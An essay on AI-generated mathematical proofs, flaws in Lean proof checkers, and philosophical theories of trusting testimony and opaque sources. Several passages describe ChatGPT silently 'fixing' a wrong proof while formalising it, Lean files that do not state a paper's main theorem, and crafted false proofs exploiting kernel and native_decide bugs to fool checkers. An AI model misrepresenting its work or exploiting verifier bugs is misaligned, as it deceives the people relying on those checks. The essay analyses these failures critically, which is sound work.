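Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. James Maynard of Oxford told reporters that he was "super excited" but found the proof "slightly unsatisfying", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Eugenia Cheng goes further and denies that the proof is mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a fine achievement but not mountaineering. One can accept both her objection and the certificate, since the helicopter in her comparison does reach the top.

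The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The two-year wait gives people time to find mistakes, which now seems less necessary, but also to understand the argument.

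### When the code and the paper differ

Alpöge published no long paper, so nobody could confuse the paper with the code. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and around 45% of them came with some Lean code. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model averaged about three hours per solution, mostly from a single prompt. A lab can evidently produce such papers much faster than anyone can examine them.

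The three papers that OpenAI withdrew all shared a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But having Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena describes this corollary as an impressive result in its own right, but it is not the conjecture. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, not that it proved their main theorems. People had not yet run all of Buzzard's tests on the rest of the code, but he saw no reason to expect it to fail them.

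Even when the code proves the paper's main theorem, it may use a different argument. In September OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the code and found that they do not match.

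They first illustrate the problem using the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In a deliberately wrong proof, they factorise the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claim that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to turn the wrong proof into Lean, it used the correct factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. A student could have shown a teacher the wrong proof with the compiled Lean file and said that a computer had verified it.

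The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work are more technical. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds on a pressure term by different arguments. The code may therefore prove the main theorem while leaving a mistake in the paper undetected.

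Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So a reader can rely on the code to know whether the theorem holds, but should check the lemma with four derivatives herself before reusing it.

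Another AI system may be able to compare the paper with the code in many cases, and the Cambridge group used ChatGPT to help find the missing derivative. But the group also argues that no algorithm can do this for every text. Mathematical prose contains ambiguities, and they claim that resolving them all is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about how often a good translator will fail on ordinary papers.

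On 26 October OpenAI announced, without public evidence, that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the forces between particles, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians objected to the secrecy. Until November, outsiders could rely only on the word of the company and its chosen committee.

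The committee then released the Lean code with an assessment, but not the long document. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues that the code proves a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. He objects to the statement that was proved and does not allege a logical error in the code. He could make this objection only after the statement became public. Woit notes that the committee had released nothing about OpenAI's other claimed results, which concerned the strong nuclear force and completing the Standard Model of particle physics. If he is right about the released part, outsiders have good reason to be wary of the company's description of the rest.

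### Flaws in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Both Lean and nanoda accepted the disproof, but it relied on a bug in the kernel.

Lean lets users define new types by building on other types. When the kernel processed some of these definitions, it dropped a parameter that did not appear in the resulting objects, so it never checked whether the user's entry for it made sense. A nonsensical entry was enough to derive a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

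Independent checkers are supposed to guard against such bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument, that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. nanoda indeed did not have Lean's bug, but it had an unrelated one, which its developer had fixed a week earlier, and Kumar's proof exploited both. de Moura reports that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier bug report. Someone who wants to fool two checkers can look for a separate bug in each, so the chance that both fail may be far higher than for an honest mistake.

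The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, a long-time developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. He would prefer to keep complicated features out of the kernel and derive them from a few simple principles, as Isabelle does.

Two days later, de Moura published opposing evidence. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. Selsam was deliberately searching for bugs, so Paulson may still have been right about proofs put forward in earnest. But his argument for a simpler kernel does not depend on that, and a project can have both a simple kernel and several checkers.

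*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a false proof that did not exploit an error in the kernel. The firm found an error in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a one-character piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty. The firm derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction, and Lean's editor showed the usual tick marks.

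However, the kernel does not run compiled programs. To use the program's answer, the proof had to call the command `native_decide`, which adds the answer as a new axiom. Anyone who printed the theorem's list of axioms could therefore see a fourth entry beside the standard three. Sutherland's check of the axioms behind the Riemann proof would have exposed a trick like this one.

The developers have added several defences since the summer. De Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that a single command can now recheck a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still make it go wrong, so the developers also translated it into Rust, which uses a different compiler,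 and called the translation con-ron.

Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close human supervision, and also helped write the Riemann proof that con-leche checked. Claude's part in both raises a concern about circularity, but the official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, and checkers built by third parties also accepted the Riemann proof. A sceptic would have to suppose that all of these programs failed on the same file. Tymoczko would still call this evidence experimental, and he would be right, because it consists of observations of how machines behaved. But it is hard to think of a long proof on paper with evidence as good.

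The checkers still have weaknesses. In the Lean Kernel Arena's tests, the experimental checker *sonanoda* rejected all 49 flawed proofs it was given. Even if those flaws were a random sample, the checker could still miss about 6% of flawed proofs, and an AI system searching for a new flaw does not pick at random. De Moura also warns that the current method of external checking does not scale to the largest libraries, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

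*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that, within a year of its publication, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the error. The bet covers subtly wrong statements as well as bugs in Lean.

More checkers would not detect a theorem that had been formalized incorrectly, because a kernel only checks whether a proof term proves the formal statement it is given. Every kernel would correctly accept a proof of the version of Fermat's theorem with `c < a`. Comparator can show that two formal statements are the same, but a person still has to judge whether one of them expresses what mathematicians mean.

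Checking that the definitions are right can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. The definitions its statement depends on fill about 5,600 lines, most of them in a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were loose enough to let in groups that do not belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and somebody would have to read the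 5,600 lines to notice the error.

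## How honesty and competence give a report its weight

Few claims outside mathematics are in a form that Lean's kernel could check. If a driver knows nothing about cars and a mechanic tells her that she needs new brakes, she has only his word to go on. He may be mistaken, or he may be lying to get the work. A simple model shows how these two risks combine.

### Competence and sincerity in one number

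Suppose the mechanic forms the correct opinion about a car's brakes with probability *c*, which measures his competence, and says what he believes with probability *s*, which measures his sincerity. The brakes either need replacing or they don't, so whenever he does not say what he believes, he says the opposite. If c = 0.95 and s = 0.90, and he lies as often when he is right as when he is wrong, his statements divide up like this:

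| | Says what he believes | Says the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Believes correctly | True, 85.5% | False, 9.5% |
| Believes wrongly | False, 4.5% | True, 0.5% |

His report is true if he is both right and sincere, or neither. The probability *r* that it is true is therefore:

r = cs + (1 − c)(1 − s)

For this mechanic, r is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker notes in *Unreliable Testimony* that, flukes aside, someone's testimony is true only if she is sincere and her belief is true. The flukes are the 0.5% in the table. One example is Sartre's prisoner, who meant to send his captors to the wrong place but sent them to the right one.

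If the brakes need replacing, the mechanic says so with probability r. If they don't, he still says they do with probability 1 − r. His report therefore has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r), which is 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1. Suppose one car in ten like hers needs new brakes. His report then raises the odds from 1:9 to about 6.1:9, and the probability from 10% to about 41%. Although he is correct 86% of the time, the driver should still think her brakes are probably fine.

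Skill cannot make up for a lack of sincerity. By the formula, r exceeds one half by 2(c − ½)(s − ½), so a mechanic who tosses a coin to decide whether to lie gives the driver no information, however much he knows about brakes. The example mechanic's likelihood ratio would rise from 6.1 to 9 if he stopped making mistakes but lied as often as before, and to 19 if he stopped lying but made as many mistakes as before. Ending the lies helps more because he lies more often than he makes mistakes.

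If a driver knows that a mechanic always lies, his answers are as useful to her as an honest mechanic's only when her question has two possible answers, because she can then believe the opposite of what he says. If she asks which part is broken and he says the clutch, she learns only that he doesn't think it is the clutch.

A driver who knows that the mechanic was right about 86 of the last 100 cars can use that figure without knowing c or s. Knowing them still helps, because competence and sincerity change for different reasons. A training course may slowly raise c. If the garage starts paying him a commission on brakes, s may fall immediately, and his old record will then overstate how far she can trust him.

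### Hume on miracles

In this model, a report makes a claim more likely than not only if the claim's prior probability is higher than 1 − r, the chance that the source says something false. For the mechanic, that threshold is 14%, which is why his report could not raise a claim's probability from 10% to above 50%.

David Hume applied a similar rule to religion in "Of Miracles" (1748). According to Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*, the idea came to him at a Jesuit college in France, while a Jesuit was telling him about a miracle in their convent. Hume's maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. When someone claims to have seen a dead man rise, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that it really happened.

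Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, takes the maxim to mean that testimony establishes a miracle only if it makes the miracle more probable than not. On this reading the maxim is correct, but it isn't specific to miracles. To conclude that people should reject reports of miracles, Hume also needs a claim about their prior probability. He supplies one by defining a miracle as a violation of a law of nature and arguing that the uniform experience that established these laws is a full "proof" against any exception.

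If Hume means that a miracle has a prior probability of zero, then no testimony could raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Richard Price, who had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, objected that experience never justifies such certainty. In his example, someone throws a solid object of unknown construction a million times, and it always lands on the same face. The thrower still cannot be certain that it will do so again. Earman adds that physicists spend much time and money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever seen. Their search would be hard to understand if past experience had reduced the probability of decay to zero.

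Hume's argument works better with a prior that is tiny but not zero. Earman supposes, for illustration, that a miracle has one chance in a hundred million. Then even if a witness would certainly report the miracle if it happened, his report makes it probable only if his chance of reporting it when it didn't happen is less than about one in a hundred million. The chance of a false report is surely much higher, because believers can deceive themselves and some will deceive others to win converts.

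Locke's king of Siam used the same reasoning when he decided that the Dutch ambassador was lying about ice. His mistake shows a weakness in the argument, since a low prior may only reflect how little the hearer has seen. Earman thinks that Hume wanted a single argument that would save him the tedium of examining reports one by one, and that no such argument is available. But he agrees that most reports of miracles, and perhaps all of them, deserve little belief when people weigh all the evidence.

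### Price's lottery

Price answered Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767). His basic point, according to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), was that Hume had underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. He also had an argument that needs only one witness. When a newspaper reports that ticket 11,423 has won the lottery, people believe it. They don't believe it any less if the lottery has more tickets, although each ticket is then less likely to win.

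Suppose the lottery has a million tickets and the newspaper gets 1% of its results wrong. The prior probability that ticket 11,423 won is one in a million, far below the 1% chance that the newspaper is wrong. If the threshold of 1 − r applied here, readers would have to disbelieve this report and every other result the newspaper prints, although 99% of them are true.

The threshold does not apply because the newspaper names one ticket out of a million rather than answering a yes-or-no question. When it makes a mistake, it could name any of 999,999 losing tickets, so it will hardly ever name 11,423. Imagine 100 million drawings. Ticket 11,423 wins about 100 of them, and the newspaper reports 99 of these wins. The ticket loses the other 99,999,900 drawings, and the newspaper names the wrong winner in 999,999 of those. If its mistakes fall evenly on the losing tickets, only about one of them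 names 11,423. So of every 100 reports that name this ticket, 99 are true.

Now suppose the editor owns ticket 11,423, and whenever the newspaper misreports a drawing he lost, it is because he printed his own number to claim the prize. The newspaper still gets 1% of results wrong, but all 999,999 false reports of drawings he lost now name his ticket.

| In 100 million drawings | Mistakes fall evenly | Editor prints his own number |
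|---|---|---|
| True reports that 11,423 won | 99 | 99 |
| False reports that 11,423 won | 1 | 999,999 |
| Chance that such a report is true | 99% | 0.01% |

The odds rule gives the same results. The prior odds that ticket 11,423 won are 1 to 999,999. If it won, the newspaper reports it with probability 0.99. If it lost, and a mistaken report is equally likely to name any losing ticket, the newspaper names it with probability 0.01/999,999. The likelihood ratio is then about 99 million, and the posterior odds are 99 to 1. With the dishonest editor, the newspaper falsely names the ticket with probability 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is only 99 and the posterior odds are 99 to 999,999, or roughly 1 to 10,000.

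Dishonesty therefore lowers a source's reliability and also puts the errors where somebody wants them, often in the claim the hearer has to judge. Even if the editor prints his own number in only one drawing out of 100,000 and the other mistakes are honest, a report that his ticket won has only about a 9% chance of being true. A reader could check thousands of old results without finding one of these lies, and would learn more by finding out who owns the ticket.

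Honest mistakes can cluster too. If the typesetter keeps misreading 11,432 as 11,423, false reports of 11,423 will be unusually common. But bad eyesight doesn't make the typesetter more likely to report the number of a ticket that somebody in the office owns.

Price argued that improbability does not in itself make testimony less credible, but he conceded that improbable events can tempt people to deceive. Earman thinks this concession is enough to support the better version of Hume's argument. Miracles appeal to religious passion and the love of wonder, so false reports are more likely to be about miracles than about other things that might have happened.

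But this is a fact about how people behave and could vary from one miracle or witness to another. The philosopher Reppert points out that testimony can strongly support an improbable event when people would probably report the event if it happened and probably wouldn't if it didn't. Probability theory alone cannot rule out that some reports of miracles meet this condition.

The mechanic is also likely to invent faults but not hide them. The model assumed that he sometimes does both, but he earns nothing by sending a customer away with worn brakes. Suppose instead that he always recommends new brakes when he thinks they are needed, and also recommends them one time in five when he thinks they aren't. With c still at 0.95, he recommends them for 96% of cars that need them and 24% of cars that don't. His recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 4, compared with 19 for an equally skilled but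 honest colleague. But if he says the brakes are fine, the driver can believe him as much as she would his colleague, because he never says so unless he believes it.

### A teacher who does not believe her own lesson

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a speaker who is insincere but reliable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of her example, a creationist called Stella teaches biology to nine- and ten-year-olds. She has read the textbooks on evolution and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she doesn't believe it herself because of her religious commitments. The pupils believe it, and Lackey argues that they come to know it.

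Stella does not want to trick anyone. Saenkum and Prabnok (2021), in *Reliability Evaluation Transmission of Testimony*, retell an earlier version of her case, in which the teacher admits that the scientific evidence is against her. She holds her view on faith, does not think she should impose it on children, and sees it as her duty to teach what the evidence supports. By the definition under which Sartre's prisoner lied, she probably lies to her class too, though it is hard to see what the class has to complain about.

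Lackey argues against the view that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has. Its defenders compare testimony to memory, since nobody can know something by remembering it unless she knew it before. Stella does not know that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she doesn't believe it, so on this view her pupils cannot learn it from her. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from what a speaker says rather than what she believes. Palermos (2011), in *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition*, reports that Lackey therefore requires the testimony itself to be reliable.

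The formula for r seems to explain Stella's reliability better than it does. On this subject she believes something false and says the opposite of what she believes, so c and s are both 0 and r is 1. Sartre's prisoner also believed something false and said the opposite, but he told the truth by luck. If his comrade had stayed in the first hiding place, the prisoner would have said the same thing, and it would have been false. Stella's lesson follows the textbook, and if the evidence had pointed to a different ancestor, she would have taught that instead. A hearer has to know what their statements depend on to tell the two apart.

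A defender of honesty can reply that the pupils are really relying on the biologists who examined the fossils and honestly reported what they found, rather than on an insincere source. Stella only passes on the biologists' testimony, which reached her through the textbook. If the biologists had invented the fossils, her lesson would be worthless, however faithfully she taught it.

This reply is right about where the pupils' knowledge comes from. But it no longer requires the speaker to be sincere, only that the people who gathered the evidence were honest and that everyone after them passed it on accurately. Stella also still has something close to honesty, since her pupils can depend on her only because she thinks it wrong to misrepresent the evidence. If she taught evolution only because the headteacher sometimes sat in on her lessons, she might stop teaching it accurately when he retired.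 She might also answer inaccurately when a pupil asked a question that the textbook didn't cover, since nobody would have told her what to say.

Another of Lackey's examples has no honest expert behind the speaker's statement. An eye doctor wrongly tells a woman called Persia that his drops will make her eyesight unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, walks outside, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. She had good reason to distrust her eyes, so she arguably didn't know there was a badger. But her eyes were working well and Fred has no reason to doubt her, so Lackey thinks he does know. Some people will find this less convincing than Stella's case. Still, in both examples the hearer seems to gain knowledge that the speaker wasn't entitled to claim for herself.

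A speaker's long record of reliability is not enough if the statement in question is unreliable. Palermos describes Lackey's example of Max, who has ten years of excellent reasons to trust his friend Ethel. During a personal crisis that nobody knows about, she tells him that someone has stolen her purse, although she has no reason to think so. By coincidence, a thief had taken it earlier that day. Max has a true belief and good grounds for trusting Ethel, but he doesn't know that her purse was stolen, because she had no evidence for what she said. Lackey therefore requires both that the statement be reliable and that the hearer have some positive reason to accept it.

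### How well people can spot a lie

American courts expect jurors to judge whether a witness is truthful partly from his demeanour on the stand. To find out how well people can tell lies from truths, Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether speakers were lying. They left out studies in which the people judging already knew the speakers, had training in spotting lies or could use aids such as a polygraph. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers. Messages typically lasted 52 seconds, and usually half were lies.

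Judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly accepted 61% of the true messages but caught only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Bond and DePaulo caution against dismissing the result, since the ability to tell lies from truths is a larger effect than most that social psychologists measure. But a judge's impression is still a poor guide to any one speaker. Judges believed 61% of the true messages and 53% of the lies, so the impression that a speaker is honest has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15.

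Suppose the driver judges from the mechanic's face that he is being honest, and her judgment is as accurate as the average in these studies. The chance that he is sincere rises from 90% to about 91%, and the chance that her car needs new brakes rises from 41% to about 43%. If she had judged him dishonest, the chance that her car needs them would have fallen to about 37%.

A later analysis by the same researchers looked at individual judges and found that experience did not help. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best judges got about 75% right, no better than the highest score that guessing would have produced. In a study with 41 judges and 16 messages, for example, one or two people could be expected to get at least 12 right by tossing a coin. Fricker cites other research in which some people did quite well, and in which judges improved after learning which of their answers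 about a particular speaker were wrong. The improvement is more encouraging than the high scores, because luck alone would not produce it.

One explanation for the poor results, mentioned in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011), is that people have a false idea of how liars behave. Levine (2018) reports that people all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people picture a liar as anxious and ashamed, while most everyday liars feel little anxiety or shame. But a truthful person may well look anxious if a lot depends on whether others believe her. In Bond and DePaulo's data, speakers with a strong motive to be believed did look more deceptive. This is a problem for jurors, who mostly see witnesses when a great deal is at stake.

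According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber use such findings against the view that a hearer needs good reasons to trust a speaker. They argue that if people cannot tell when others are lying, people rarely have such reasons. If the view were right, people would then know far less from testimony than everyone supposes.

Fricker replies that the experiments remove most of what people normally use to judge a speaker. She compares them to a test of eyesight in a building full of holograms and trick mirrors, where the visitors' mistakes would reveal little about how well they see at home. Outside the laboratory, a hearer often knows whether this kind of person tends to be truthful about this kind of subject, whether the speaker has lied before and, most importantly, whether he has a motive to lie now. The hearer can also treat a doubtful claim with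 caution instead of having to call it true or false. According to Palermos, Lackey lists similar clues. For example, a traveller who needs directions can ask someone who looks like a local instead of another tourist.

The lottery example supports what Fricker says about motives. Learning that nobody at the newspaper has a stake in ticket 11,423 may raise the credibility of a report that it won from 0.01% to 99%. Studying the editor's face, with a likelihood ratio of 1.15, would barely change the report's credibility.

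Background knowledge also has limits. A past record includes only the lies that somebody discovered, so a skilled liar may have a clean one. Fricker also accepts that people can lose their ability to judge others when they move. She imagines Ella, a teenager whose friends rarely lie and blush when they do. Ella can tell when one of them is lying, but she can't do the same at a new school where pupils lie often and well. Clues to competence also depend on the surroundings. A man's oily overalls are a good reason to trust him about a car in a place where garages train their staff, but a weaker reason where anyone can buy the overalls.

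For these reasons, Fricker claims only that the experiments do not show that people are bad at judging testimony in everyday life, and leaves open how good they are. If people turn out to be too gullible, she thinks they can learn to be more careful, at least by suspending judgement when they know they cannot tell whether to trust a speaker. The driver can find out whether the mechanic earns a commission on brakes, even if she never learns to judge his honesty from his face.

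## Whether reliability is enough when the reasons cannot be inspected

A driver can look for reasons to trust her mechanic, for example by asking whether he earns a commission. Suppose she asks nothing and believes him when he says her brakes are worn, and he happens to be honest and very good at his job. If a source's reliability is enough for knowledge, she knows that her brakes are worn. If she also needs some reason to think he is reliable, she has a true belief but not knowledge, because she was only lucky in her choice of garage.

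### Trusting speakers by default

Reductionists think that the second driver does not know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require a hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Trust in testimony then reduces to perception, memory and inference. The view goes back to Hume, who held that people rely on witnesses only because they have observed that reports usually agree with the facts.

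No one has enough evidence of their own to show that testimony in general is reliable. Someone who personally checked one claim a day for fifty years would get through about 18,000, most of them about shops, buses and the weather, and would have tested very little history or medicine. Coady pressed this objection, and Graham calls it the paucity of evidence argument in *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*. Other people's checks do not help, because a hearer who supports Alice's word with Bill's, and Bill's with Carly's, is still relying on testimony. The general claim is also too coarse, since friends who are always right about their own taste in music may often be wrong about politics.

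Elizabeth Fricker asks only for reasons to think that this particular speaker is sincere and competent on this occasion. A driver can have such reasons about a mechanic who sent her away last year without charging her. A three-year-old has none, yet he seems to learn a great deal from his parents. Fricker makes an exception for small children. The exception is awkward because an adult's reasons for trusting a mechanic draw on what she learned about cars and money as a child, mostly by being told.

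Non-reductionists such as Thomas Reid, Coady and Tyler Burge think that hearers may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Reid argued that if people learned to trust from experience, their trust would grow as they got older, but it is strongest in childhood and experience restrains it (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Burge argues in "Content Preservation" (1993) that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is a sign of truth, so a hearer may accept the message by default.

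Reid's observation shows that people start by trusting, but not that they are right to. Reductionists object that default trust permits gullibility, since it would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger just because she knows nothing against him. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but also no reason to think that the aliens use these words as English speakers do.

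Christopher Green replied with a parallel case about eyesight. A man suddenly finds himself in a strange place and sees objects through what looks like a window. For all he knows, it is a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. Green argues that if the man is entitled to believe what he sees without ruling this out, the finder is entitled to believe the notebook. But it isn't obvious that the man is entitled to believe what he sees, so the comparison will not convince anyone who found the notebook case worrying.

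In practice, the two camps are closer than these examples suggest. Fricker wants hearers to watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson answered that a non-reductionist can require this too, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their remaining dispute may be about a label.

Paul Faulkner takes a middle position. He thinks a hearer needs more support for a belief than someone relying on sight does, because speakers, unlike visible objects, can lie. On Graham's reading, Faulkner requires support for the speaker's sincerity but not for his competence. Critics point out that people can also deceive our eyes, for example by putting wax fruit in a bowl.

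Lackey takes another middle position, requiring both that the statement be reliable and that the hearer have some reason to accept it. The hearer's reasons need only be good enough that trusting the speaker is not irrational. On this view, the driver who asked nothing would know about her brakes if, say, she could see that the garage was a proper business with other customers. This seems about right for ordinary life.

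### Norman and Truetemp

Unlike a mechanic, who could explain his reasons if the driver asked, some sources cannot explain theirs. Philosophers have used imaginary sources of this kind to attack reliabilism, the view Goldman defended in 1979.

In "Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge" (1980), Laurence BonJour describes Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but he is aware of no basis for the belief. BonJour argues that Norman is irrational to hold it and that the reliability of a power he knows nothing about cannot make it rational.

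In an example from Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), a surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He is only slightly puzzled that he keeps thinking about the temperature, and he never checks a thermometer. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is correct, so he doesn't know the temperature.

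Goldman gave two replies. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), he argued that Norman's belief is reliable but that Norman has overlooked a reason to doubt it. If he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed some sign of it by now, so he ought to conclude that he is not and give up the belief. This reply keeps reliability as the main requirement and adds that the believer must not have good grounds for distrusting the process, whether or not he uses them. It works less well for someone who has only just become clairvoyant, because he would have had little time to notice any signs.

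Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs against a mental list of good and bad ways of forming them. Sight and memory are on the good side, and clairvoyance resembles things on the bad side. On this account, people condemn Norman's belief without considering how reliable his clairvoyance is in BonJour's example. This explains the reaction but doesn't show that it is correct. Other reliabilists, including Jack Lyons, add a condition about where the ability came from. Eyesight meets the condition because evolution and learning shaped it, but Truetemp's device does not, because a surgeon put it in overnight.

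The reaction may also be too unstable to support the argument. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) found that people were more willing to say that Truetemp had knowledge after reading about someone who made a lucky guess, and less willing after reading about a clear case of knowledge.

Norman has no access to whatever makes his belief true, and he has no evidence that his power is reliable. These two problems are easy to confuse. If he kept a diary and found that his last 200 hunches about the president were all correct, he would have evidence of reliability but still no idea how he did it. Few people would then call his next hunch irrational. Most users of AI systems are closer to Norman with the diary than without it, because they know roughly what sort of thing they are using and have heard something about its record.

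### Which record counts

Norman's diary would support his next hunch about the president, but it is unclear whether it would support a hunch about the king of Spain. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998) that reliabilists have no principled way to settle this. Every belief comes from one particular sequence of events, which belongs to many types of process. Someone who recognises a maple through a window is using her eyes, looking at a tree, and looking at a tree through glass on a sunny afternoon. Each type produces its own proportion of true beliefs, and reliabilism does not specify which proportion determines whether she is justified.

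Suppose pharmacists have asked an AI system 10,000 questions about medicines and later checked all the answers. A pharmacist now asks it about a rare drug for a child.

| Class that includes her question | Answers checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions about medicines | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Questions about children | 1,100 | 940 | 85% |
| Questions about rare drugs | 1,000 | 760 | 76% |
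| Questions about rare drugs for children | 100 | 40 | 40% |

All four figures are correct, and her question belongs to all four classes. If reliability means being right more often than not, the answer comes from a reliable process in the first three rows and an unreliable one in the last. She could narrow the class further to rare drugs for children with kidney disease. If there were only four such questions and the system got them all right, that would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that is right half the time would do the same once in 16 tries on average. If she keeps narrowing, she reaches a class that contains only her own question, where the share correct is either 0% or 100% and she does not know which.

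The system's accuracy also depends on who uses it. The other 1,000 questions about children concerned common drugs, and the system got 900 of them right. In a children's hospital where half the questions concern rare drugs, the same system would therefore be right about 65% of the time.

Reliabilists have proposed ways to pick the right class. Juan Comesaña suggests the type "believing this on the basis of that evidence". The answer then depends on what the pharmacist's evidence includes, such as whether she considered that the patient is a child. Erik Olsson points out that people mostly agree on an everyday category when they describe how someone formed a belief. But the everyday description here would be "she asked the AI about a medicine", which gives the most misleading figure in the table, 95%.

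The pharmacist does not need to solve the philosophical problem. She should use the narrowest class that has enough cases and differs from the rest in a way that she can see might matter, so she should work with 40%. This requires a record of whether each patient was a child. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes a similar demand from the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, that a claim about reliability needs a method for setting the range over which reliability is measured.

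### What opacity is

The pharmacist's other option would be to look at how the system reached its answer. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called the obstacle "epistemic opacity" in his work on computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if, given her nature, she could not know them all.

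In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) understand opacity in terms of justification. A process is opaque to a person when she cannot know the steps of an argument for its result, either because she has no access to them or because she cannot survey them, meaning check them in a finite time. This generalises Tymoczko's complaint about the four-colour theorem. Opacity is relative to the person, so a short program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to somebody who knows how the processor's circuits work, since she can justify every step.

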